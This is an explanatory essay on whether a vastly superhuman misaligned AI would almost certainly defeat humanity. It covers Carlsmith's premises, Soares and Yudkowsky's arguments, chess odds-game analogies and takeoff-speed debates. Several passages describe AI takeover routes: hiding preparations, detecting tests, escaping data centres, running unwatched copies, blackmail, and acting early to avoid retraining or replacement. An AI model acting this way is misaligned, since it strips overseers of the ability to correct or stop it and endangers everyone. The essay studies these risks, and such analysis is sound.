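# The argument that a decisively superhuman AI makes every later step to catastrophe near-certain

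## The steps between a misaligned AI and catastrophe

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems kill every human being, or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Most discussion of it concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. After such a system was built, several further things would have to happen before it caused a catastrophe, and any of them might not. The company that built the system might notice what it was doing and switch it off. Governments might act together against it. The system might lack the factories, workers or weapons to achieve its goals.

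A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans and human organisations at almost every cognitive task. Some people who study the risk think it would get past governments, armies and shortages of equipment almost whatever people did. Their claim that vast superhuman ability makes the later steps to catastrophe near-certain is called the decisive-capability argument. If it is right, the chance of catastrophe depends mostly on whether anyone builds a misaligned superintelligence, and that looks like a technical question. Critics reply that capability will grow gradually, that people will respond, that physical work takes time, and that killing everyone is very hard.

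### Why people split the risk into steps

There are no past cases from which to estimate this risk, so the estimate has to come from an argument. An argument that concludes only that the risk is "significant" is of little use to readers. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the path to catastrophe into six premises and puts a probability on each. Carlsmith wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and first made it public in April 2021. He explains that he includes the figures to communicate his best guesses and to let other people disagree with him productively. A reader who expects slower progress in AI, for example, can change one number and keep the rest.

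Carlsmith also discusses a drawback of splitting, the "multiple-stage fallacy". This is the alleged error of dividing an event into many steps and giving each a moderate probability, so that the product comes out too low. He replies that squeezing an argument into one or two premises has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many separate things must all go wrong.

### Carlsmith's six premises

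The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, named for three properties. They have *advanced* capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. They have agentic *planning*, meaning they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have *strategic* awareness, meaning their models of the world represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. An APS system need not be close to superintelligent.

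The table gives the premises in plain words, under the short names that forecasters later used for them. All have a deadline of 2070. Each probability is conditional on all the premises above it being true, and the last column gives the running product.

| Premise | What it states | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
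| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Making a system that would not seek power against people's wishes is much harder than making one that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
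| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is the report's figure of about 5 per cent by 2070. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit every premise, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He also asks readers to treat the numbers as very rough. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1 per cent to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood.

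Carlsmith has since raised his estimate. In a note of May 2022 he put the total at more than 10 per cent by 2070, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises, so it is unclear which steps he had come to think more likely. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post of November 2025 about his move to one of the leading AI companies, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology these companies are building destroys the entire future of the human species. That probability has no end date, so it is hard to compare with the 2070 figures. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed with the original estimate that the risk was at least 5 per cent, but called that number much too low.

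### Why each probability must assume the earlier steps

The conditional probability of an event is its probability given that something else is true. For example, a guest travels to a wedding by two trains, and the first is late on 20 per cent of days. She misses her connection 70 per cent of the time when the first train is late and 5 per cent of the time when it is on time, so she misses the connection on 18 per cent of days overall (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05).

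The first train runs late on 20 per cent of days, and the guest misses her connection on 70 per cent of those days, so both happen on 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 per cent, of days. Multiplying 20 per cent by 18 per cent, the share of all days on which she misses her connection, would give 3.6 per cent, about a quarter of the true answer. The 18 per cent figure is accurate, but it includes the days when the first train is on time. Multiplying such averages works only when the events are independent.

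A third event, that she arrives after the ceremony has begun, brings out the rest of the rule. It is not enough to know that she missed her connection. If she missed it because she stopped for coffee, she can take the next train and may still be in time. If she missed it because the first train ran an hour late, she had already used up her spare time before she reached the platform. The probability of the third event therefore has to assume both of the earlier ones:

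P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

With more steps, each new factor still has to assume everything before it. Carlsmith builds his product this way. His 40 per cent for Disempowerment is his estimate for a world in which people have built APS systems, found them hard to align, used them anyway, and already suffered a trillion dollars of damage. His overall estimate of the chance that AI disempowers humanity by 2070 is closer to 5 per cent. He warns that people may find it hard to imagine such a world fully when they choose their number, and may drift towards a figure that suits the actual world.

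### Upstream steps, downstream steps and the question between them

Upstream steps determine whether a powerful misaligned AI comes to exist and is in use. Downstream steps come after such an AI acts against people. People's responses must fail, the AI's logistics must hold, and its means of doing harm must work. Of the six premises, Timelines, Incentives and Alignment difficulty are upstream, and Disempowerment is downstream. High-impact failures is partly both. Whether a deployed system starts seeking power is upstream, but the premise also requires a trillion dollars of damage, and one of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting it is that people may respond well to smaller failures beforehand. Catastrophe is a judgement about how bad the loss of power would be, rather than an event.

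Disempowerment involves many steps. Carlsmith uses "correction" for the case where people notice an AI seeking power and stop it. A laboratory could shut down a system it caught trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be harder to stop. To get from there to lasting control, an AI might have to hide its activities, obtain money and computing power, defeat the cyber defences of its day, and either run automated factories or find people willing to work for it. It might also need new technology, and some kinds of science require laboratories and physical experiments. Carlsmith notes that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of disempowering all of humanity. But he also thinks that a world that had let things get that far would be in dire trouble. His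 40 per cent estimate is a compromise between these two considerations.

What the 40 per cent does not fix is how capable the AI is. Carlsmith distinguishes "better than human" from "arbitrarily capable" and expects that misaligned systems could fall at many points in between. He adds that beating the best individual worker, even by a wide margin, does not imply beating the best human organisations equipped with the best technology, including AI that works as people intend. His figure is therefore an average over weaker and stronger systems. Let D stand for disempowerment, E for the truth of all the earlier premises, and S for the AI's being vastly superhuman. Then:

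P(D given E) = P(S given E) × P(D given S and E) + P(not S given E) × P(D given not S and E)

The decisive-capability argument concerns one term on the right-hand side, P(D given S and E), which its proponents put close to 1. This is compatible with Carlsmith's 40 per cent, but anyone who accepts both must think there is at most about a 40 per cent chance that the AI is vastly superhuman when misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. People can therefore disagree about the downstream steps in two ways. They may disagree about how strong the AI is likely to be when it acts, or they may agree that it is vastly superhuman and still disagree about whether it wins. Whether the decisive-capability argument succeeds depends on the second disagreement, which is about whether the downstream steps still carry any real uncertainty if the AI is vastly superhuman.

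Vast ability is only one way for AI to gain power. In their review *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) organize the case for AI risk around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, how they might get it, why that could lead to catastrophe, and why anyone would build and deploy them. They give three answers to the second question. AI systems might be far more capable than people, which the philosophers call supercapability. They might be very numerous, because software is easy to copy. Or people might willingly hand them power because they are useful, as a military might hand over control of its drones. The decisive-capability argument relies only on supercapability, so someone who rejects that argument could still worry about the number of AI systems or about people gradually giving up control.

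If the later steps to catastrophe are uncertain, people who understand how ministries behave in an emergency, how long a chip factory takes to build or what a pathogen can do have much to contribute. If a superintelligence would win regardless, their knowledge adds little, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about whether people will build such a system and whether they can align it.

Some disagreement about AI risk seems to depend on how likely a misaligned AI is to go on to cause a catastrophe. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term predictions), put it at 0.12 per cent. The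 forecasting company Good Judgment also asked superforecasters to assess Carlsmith's premises one at a time. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that they gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith had to Timelines, Incentives and Alignment difficulty, and much lower ones to the other three. They thought it more likely than he did that people will build dangerous systems, but much less likely that those systems will defeat human efforts to stop them. Their figures do not show how capable an AI they had in mind, so they may have doubted that a vastly superhuman AI would win, or that the AI would be vastly superhuman at all.

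### Disempowerment and extinction

Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. Extinction is the death of every human being. Extinction always involves disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than disempowerment.

Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise is about control. He compares humans to chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to the world even though no single person or institution rules it. Humans could likewise lose control to many competing AI systems, even if none dominated the others. Carlsmith lists destruction and extinction among the ways of disempowering people, but he points out that a misaligned system could gain most of its power peacefully, for instance by selling goods and services that people want.

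The Catastrophe premise covers the step from lost control to an existential catastrophe. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. A world in which people survive but are powerless could meet that definition. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims that each need support. Carlsmith gives this step a 95 per cent probability. Superforecasters have disputed that figure, but he thinks the question is largely ethical, and that a good forecasting record therefore carries less weight.

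The decisive-capability argument may succeed for permanent AI control but fail for human extinction. To take control permanently, an AI needs to overcome those who could stop it, mainly governments, armies and the companies that run its hardware. To cause extinction, it must also reach people who pose no threat to it, in every remote settlement and shelter. Lasting control would give it plenty of time to do so, and people might die out without any deliberate killing if the AI ruined their food, water or breathable air. But it would still need a reason to kill them or be indifferent to whether they lived, and greater capability does not by itself produce either.

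## The case that a vastly superhuman AI would almost certainly win

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world against all opposition. The idea is central to Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He worries about an AI that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon, but not much about one that earns a fortune on the stock market.

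Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades. In September 2025 he and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", they argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

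1. Cognition is the bottleneck on decisive power. People lack a decisive strategic advantage mainly because nobody knows how to get one, and only secondarily because they lack materials or workers.
2. A mind vastly better than its opponents' finds ways to win that they cannot foresee.
3. It needs only one of those ways to work.
4. It moves openly against people only when it expects to win.

If all four are true, a vastly superhuman and misaligned AI would almost certainly complete the downstream steps, which leaves only the upstream steps in real doubt. Soares put the probability of the downstream stage at 95 per cent.

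### Why thinking might be the bottleneck

Soares defends the first premise by arguing that nearly everything else an AI would need is already for sale. Anyone with an internet connection can obtain currency anonymously and hire strangers to do physical work, including laboratory work such as making RNA, without meeting them. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI might blackmail people with stolen secrets, break into the systems that run critical infrastructure, and eventually take control of machinery and robots. They also give a real example: @Truth_Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X, asked its audience for money to hire a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. People will evidently give money to an AI, but $50 million is far short of a decisive strategic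 advantage.

On this view, money cannot buy the knowledge of what to ask the laboratory to make. Soares's favourite example is nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules. Living cells contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions, and he thinks a mind that had mastered protein folding could use them to make such machines. He imagines the machines spreading unnoticed into every person's bloodstream and then killing everyone at once. The argument does not depend on this example. He argues more generally that physics has turned out to contain many things people could exploit once they understood them, such as electricity and nuclear fission, and that molecular engineering can achieve at least what trees and viruses already do.

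He also thinks that a large amount of poor thinking is no substitute for good thinking. With 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers, he could do a lot that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds.

In a 2025 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares also appeals to history. Humans started out naked on the savannah, without tools or industry, and eventually built factories that make computer chips. This is good evidence that intelligence can gain enormous physical power from almost nothing. It is weaker evidence that thinking was what limited their progress, because they also spent thousands of years mining, building and trying things that failed.

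Carlsmith raised a different doubt in his replies to Soares. Stories about an AI taking over seemed to him to rely mostly on nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking ability. Without them, he found it harder to see how an AI could win through persuasion, ordinary economic success or the seizure of conventional weapons. Soares answered that these technologies would easily be sufficient, and added that an AI might also hack human minds directly or exploit undiscovered physics. His answer assumes that enough of these capabilities are achievable, which depends on physics and biology as well as on the AI's intelligence.

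### Why one route might be enough

Soares argues that an AI that did not care about humanity could choose from a much wider range of actions, including cruder and more destructive ones, than people trying to use AI to end the danger. Those people would have to stop every other dangerous system while keeping the world in good shape.

Suppose a superhuman AI has ten possible routes to victory, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. A critic could reasonably doubt each route in turn, but having all ten makes the AI very likely to win.

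However, the independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose every route requires the AI to prepare in secret for a year, and there is a 50 per cent chance that people discover the preparations and stop the AI in that time. Then all ten routes can fail for the same reason, and the total falls to about 49 per cent. A failed attempt might also alert people and lead them to close off the remaining routes. So the premise works best if the AI can judge in advance which route is strong, which depends on its skill rather than on the number of routes.

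### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their confidence by comparing the conflict to a game against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. We can safely predict that Stockfish will beat a particular person, even though nobody can say which moves it will play.

Chess ratings can be used to estimate how rarely a much weaker player beats a stronger one. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a blog post by titotal, gives Stockfish's rating as 3549 and titotal's own as about 1100. By this formula, titotal would be expected to win roughly one game in 1.3 million.

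Soares offered another version when the host of Clearer Thinking asked what the last weeks before a catastrophe would look like. Soares said he could predict that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, would beat a six-year-old, but that it is much harder to predict the board just before the end. His "wild guess" was that there would not be much visible warning.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes "easy calls" from "hard calls". Adler explains in his review of the book that easy calls predict the state a system will end up in whatever path it takes. For example, an ice cube will melt in a cup of water, even though nobody can predict the movements of the individual molecules. Hard calls predict the path, where small changes can make a large difference.

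Yudkowsky and Soares do not rest their case on one scenario. The second part of their book tells a story in which an AI defeats humanity, but only as an illustration. Any plan that people can write down is the weaker player's guess at what the stronger player would do, and someone who could always name the chess engine Stockfish's next move could play as well as Stockfish. Showing that a particular plan would fail therefore shows only that the AI would need a different one.

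That is a reasonable answer to a critic of one scenario, but it leaves the general claim without much direct evidence. We are confident about Stockfish because it has played a huge number of games against rated opponents, but there is no record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence. The chess example proves that it can be reasonable to predict a winner without predicting the moves, but not that it is reasonable in a conflict with a superintelligence.

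### How a chess game differs from a conflict over the world

Chess players start with equal armies, see the whole board and take turns. Moving a piece costs nothing and never goes wrong.

Some of these features hold the stronger player back. titotal, who is sceptical of the analogy, accepts that hidden information, new technology, betrayal and a much larger choice of strategies would all favour the more intelligent side. Readers went further when they discussed the experiment on the forum LessWrong, under the title *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. One compared chess with noughts and crosses, a game so small that any competent player can draw against an opponent of unlimited intelligence. Chess leaves more room for skill, and the physical world leaves vastly more. Another pointed out that a program that thinks very fast still has to wait for its opponent to move in chess, but could make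 a thousand moves for every human one in a real conflict.

Other differences favour the weaker side. A chess program can work out the exact result of each move, but actions in the world have uncertain results, and past a certain point more intelligence does little to reduce that uncertainty. One reader gave the example of a brilliant weather forecaster, who would struggle to predict the weather on a given day next year any better than anyone else. Fast thinking also helps less when the next step is to wait for a delivery or for cells to grow.

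At the start of a conflict, humanity would have nearly all the world's weapons, factories and workers, and the AI would have very few. Chess players can test the effect of an imbalance like this in "odds" games, a long-standing tradition in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing.

### Can extra pieces make up for less skill?

titotal played Stockfish at several handicaps. With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two bishops removed, the score was about even. With only a rook removed, titotal lost about 20 games before managing a draw, and needed some 30 more to win one. The winning method was to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale of piece values, a queen's advantage means 39 points against 30, and after both sides lose their bishops and knights it becomes 27 against 18, which is a bigger advantage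 in proportion. titotal concluded that some imbalance in resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome. By this reasoning, a less intelligent AI that cooperated with people might also be able to defeat a more intelligent one that had turned against them.

Stockfish was a poor choice for this experiment because it picks its moves as though its opponent will always find the best reply. It therefore does little to set traps for a player who makes mistakes. Developers of another program, Leela Chess Zero, have since made versions specially for odds games. *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on a search method for these versions, reports that under the earlier method, examining more positions improved the program's play only up to about 800 positions at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Beyond that, the program began to play like the strongest ordinary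 engines, which are worse at odds chess. The new method raised the program's rating against human players online by about 150 points.

The specialised programs do far better than Stockfish did against titotal. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the programs, gives the scores of three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) also covered the knight-odds match. The table adds results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

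| Program's handicap | Human side | Time for each human player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes a game) | Program won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Program won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drawn match |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Xiong won 20–14 |
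| Rook | Strong players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Program won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | Classical (hours a game) | Benjamin won the match |

Xiong's win was exceptional. Several other grandmasters and nine international masters, the rank below, tried the same challenge, and none managed an even score.

Extra thinking time, like extra pieces, helped people a lot against the faster program. In Jerusalem, the humans had hours to think while the program played up to a dozen games at once at blitz speed, and its results matched those of a player rated 2321. When grandmasters from the world's top 50 played it in blitz at the same rook handicap, its results matched a rating of 2909. Benjamin's win, with a knight's advantage and classical thinking time, fits the same pattern.

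An advantage in pieces is also worth less to weak players. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, says that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points near international master level, but perhaps only 50 among average eight-year-olds, who constantly lose pieces by accident. Even in Jerusalem, nobody beat the program with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some players with 90 to 92 per cent lost.

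This makes it important to know how good humanity would be at a conflict with an AI. One LessWrong reader compared people to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and still forgets half the rules. If that is right, the world's armies and factories are a much smaller advantage than they seem. Generals, police forces and security engineers have practiced a lot against human opponents, but never against a superintelligence.

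The odds games show that material can beat skill, which refutes the simple claim that the better mind always wins. They also show that the material needed is easy to underestimate. titotal had a Lichess blitz rating of 1200 and a result at queen odds that looked decisive, but by March 2025 Kaufman estimated that a player needed a rating of about 2550 to break even with the specialised program at those odds. Kaufman expected limits to exist, but said that the developers kept passing limits they had believed in.

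### Would the AI have to accept the handicap?

titotal has in mind an AI that people discover early. The world's militaries would unite against it while it still depended on humans for electricity and for the computers it ran on, and it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile" aimed at a server farm.

Several LessWrong readers replied that a clever AI would never let itself get into this position, because it would hide, make allies and gather resources in secret, none of which a chess player can do. Soares makes the same point about unplugging the machine, arguing that a superintelligence would not let people learn there was a problem until it was too late for them to solve it. He thinks it would recognise when people were testing it, escape from the data centre where they thought it was, and make smaller versions of itself that could run on computers nobody was watching. The argument therefore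 requires the AI to avoid fighting until its position is good, not to win from a hopeless one.

This makes the fourth premise more important than the comparison with Stockfish suggests. The AI might not be able to wait, because its developer may plan to retrain or replace it, or a rival company may be about to release a stronger system with different goals. Such an AI might do better to act at once with a 30 per cent chance of success than to wait and have none.

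The AI could also be wrong about its chances. In an April 2025 game against Leela Chess Zero, Stockfish evaluated its own position as practically a certain win. Leela then gave up its queen to set up a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent's pieces cannot enter, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. Stockfish is far better at chess than people overall, but human players can easily see what it missed, according to The Spectator Australia.

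A takeover would be much harder to judge than a chess position, because it has never happened before. Soares says that humanity's first theories are always a little bit off, and that this is why building a superintelligence is so dangerous for people, who would not get a second try. An AI planning a takeover would have a similar problem, because it could test parts of its plan in secret but could not rehearse the whole plan, though it would presumably make fewer errors than people do.

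A defender can reply that an AI which badly misjudged its chances would not be vastly superhuman. This saves the premise by making good judgement part of the definition, but the stricter definition also lowers the chance that the first dangerous misaligned AI is vastly superhuman.

### An unforeseeable route and a route that exists

The chess analogy can blur the claim that people could not foresee how a superintelligence would win with the claim that it has a way to win. The first could be true even if the second is false. Nobody can name a winning plan against a competent player of noughts and crosses, because there isn't one. Likewise, once Leela had built its fortress, Stockfish could not win, however well it played.

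Our failure to name a route is, if anything, slight evidence that none exists. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a route exists, and that if one did, people would have had a 30 per cent chance of finding it by now. If no one has found one, the probability that a route exists falls to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41 per cent. The drop is small, and it would be smaller still if only a superintelligence could find the route.

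So the belief that a route exists needs its own support. The best support is the history of technology, which contains many powerful possibilities that earlier generations could not have described. Carlsmith treats dangers people cannot currently think of as plausibly the largest category. But entire societies developed most of these past discoveries over decades, and their rivals then copied them. An AI starting from modest resources would need a discovery that let it overcome every rival before they could respond. Such a discovery may well exist, but the historical record does not make it close to certain.

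The argument does not rest on a particular scenario, but a convincing one would strengthen it. If people could show that a particular plan would work, they would prove that a way to win exists, since a superintelligence could use that plan or a better one. Refuting a plan proves much less, because others remain. A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, counts whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among three open questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle.

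### The version in which a small edge is enough

Some people who expect AI to win do not think it needs to be vastly superhuman. In their book's story, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would be enough. As AI Frontiers explains, such an AI could copy itself almost instantly, whereas a human adult takes about 20 years to produce. The copies could work around the clock, think much faster than people and coordinate perfectly on one goal. This argument depends more on numbers and speed than on ideas that people could never have.

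*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an online essay, argues more generally that an AI would only have to make decisions slightly more reliably than any combination of people opposing it, because small advantages build on one another. It would not need magical powers or new physics. The essay illustrates the value of consistency with a rating scale for the team video game Dota 2, on which every additional 1,500 points supposedly triples a player's odds of winning. A player rated 14,000 in a match of players rated 2,000 would have odds of 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1.

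A gap of 12,000 points is very large. On the same scale, a 150-point edge gives a player only about a 53 per cent chance of winning a game. The essay also defines intelligence as the ability to determine what happens despite opposition, so an AI more intelligent than humanity in that sense wins by definition. The definition leaves open whether an AI that outperforms people at research, planning and persuasion would also have this ability.

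A small edge in each contest can make overall victory almost certain if there are enough contests. Suppose two sides bet one unit at a time until one of them has everything. The AI starts with *k* of the *n* units and wins each bet with probability 0.53. Its chance of ending up with everything is (1 − rᵏ) / (1 − rⁿ), where r = 0.47 / 0.53. That chance is 16 per cent if it starts with one unit out of ten, 70 per cent with ten out of 100, and above 99.99 per cent with 100 out of 1,000. The AI starts with a tenth of the units each time, but its chance rises because each bet is a smaller share of the total.

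A reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* made a similar objection to relying on small advantages, arguing that in an uncertain world intelligence helps on average over a long time but might not decide a single contest, such as a struggle for world domination. The betting model supports that objection for a sudden war but undermines it for slow competition, if people keep competing on the same terms while they lose. An AI with only a small advantage would therefore do better to compete for contracts, customers and government work over many years than to risk everything on one attack.

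## The reply that capability grows gradually

The comparison with Stockfish assumes an enormous gap in ability. Critics of the decisive-capability argument doubt that the first misaligned AI to act against people would have such a lead. It might be only somewhat better than the best humans, far better at some skills than at others, and one of many AIs of similar strength.

This reply is about P(S given E), the chance that the AI is vastly superhuman when it acts, not about whether such an AI would win. If the AI will probably be weaker than that, the near-certainty does not apply to most of the cases that matter.

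### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. That weaker system would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as with the stronger one. When a superintelligence arrived, other AIs would already be nearly as strong.

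Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even this would be fast by recent standards, since doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent for the world economy in recent decades. He thinks the disagreement is mostly about the time before powerful AI arrives. He pictures people responding to it in a world already in upheaval, while his opponents picture a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

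The debate is older than Christiano's post. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the gradualist side back to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected the first advanced AIs to be uploaded human brains. Yudkowsky has long pointed to evolution. Chimpanzee and human brains are biologically similar, and the two species split recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans build cities. He suggests that intelligence may have a missing ingredient, and that a system that acquires it pulls ahead very quickly. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so it left easy improvements unmade. He argues that AI companies want their systems to be useful at every stage, so they will not leave such improvements unmade for long.

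Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the post again in writing. Yudkowsky objected to presenting slow takeoff as the view on which AI matters sooner, because people who hold it usually think AI's large effects are still to come. Since then, annual growth has not reached 19 per cent and no superintelligence has appeared, so Christiano's test is unresolved.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman reject the idea that AI would take over by playing "3-dimensional chess". One of their reasons is that the future is very hard to predict. A plan to take over the world depends on a long series of predictions about how governments, companies and other AIs will react. If much of that uncertainty would remain for any mind, a somewhat better planner gains less from its ability than a chess program does.

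### Does a slightly weaker mind get slightly weaker results?

Christiano's argument depends on usefulness rising fairly smoothly with ability, but Soares thinks it often doesn't. His example, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, is an AI that can get 90 per cent of the way to working out how its nanomachines would behave in the real world. That doesn't let it build nanomachines with 90 per cent of the effect, because an unfinished design may do nothing.

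Carlsmith, unconvinced, replied that a version of Microsoft Word that works 90 per cent as well is very different from one that works fully, but that the program still improved steadily from one version to the next. Planes also improved gradually. There is a sharp difference between flying and not flying, yet the first powered planes, in 1903, travelled only hundreds of feet, and it took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. Soares conceded that someone 90 per cent of the way to a protein factory could do "a lot of cool things", but said they could not save 90 per cent of the world with it.

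These positions are closer than they look, because a half-finished technology can be valuable, as Carlsmith says, even if the feat that wins a war needs the finished one. The decisive-capability argument depends on what everyone else has when one AI completes the technology. An air force would have been overwhelming against a country that had never seen a plane, but much less so against one whose planes were two years behind.

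Carlsmith found the comparison between trained software engineers and six-year-olds more persuasive. He thought it plausible that a model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) would think much better, and that developers would cross that gap quickly. A reader of the exchange then noticed a flaw in the example, which is that poor thinkers can sometimes become good ones if they have the time. With a million hours of six-year-olds' time, you could use 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, to let a child grow up and train as an engineer, and still have 800,000 hours left for skilled work.

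Soares applied the same idea to damage. He suspects that few AIs could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. Developers might spend years taking a system from the level of a rat to that of a monkey in some field, and then pass the dangerous threshold "in a weekend". Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and was considering a stronger link between his premises about damage and disempowerment. If Soares is right, most systems that can do that much damage can also kill everyone, so Carlsmith's 40 per cent for Disempowerment is too low.

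### How AI could speed up AI research

Even if capability has grown gradually so far, it may not continue to, because AI systems that do AI research could produce better systems that do it faster still. Soares's argument does not depend on this feedback. He told Carlsmith that by the time AI contributes significantly to AI progress, "you're squarely in the endgame", and that feedback might determine whether the endgame lasts three months or three years. He thought humanity's chances depended far more on how prepared it was. But the length of the endgame matters to anyone who expects the first dangerous AI to be only slightly ahead.

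The most detailed case comes from Forethought, a research organisation. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider an AI that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Soon after building it, the company could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that automated researchers will increase each leading American laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands. These researchers would look for better training methods, model designs, data and tools. Such software improvements get more out of the same chips, so this feedback loop of AI improving AI would not have to wait for new factories.

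Diminishing returns push the other way, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson put both forces into one number, *r*. It is the number of times software capacity doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. For one more doubling of capacity, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But the automated researchers are also twice as productive as they were one doubling ago. Each doubling therefore takes

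2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. The table supposes, as Eth and Davidson do for illustration, that the first doubling takes a month.

| Value of *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
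| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | Under 5 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | Under 3 months |

In the last row, the model allows any number of further doublings within the same three months. No real process could do that, and Eth and Davidson accept that physical limits must eventually bring *r* down. But they see no reason for those limits to lie just above the human level.

Eth and Davidson estimate *r* using work by the research group Epoch AI, which compared how fast algorithms improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it was 0.8, and for two older kinds of problem-solving software it was 1.1 and 3.5. Eth and Davidson raise their guess to between 1 and 4 to include improvements that these figures miss. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power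 grew throughout the period the data cover but stays fixed in their scenario. They give a 30 to 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate with fixed hardware if society did not prevent it.

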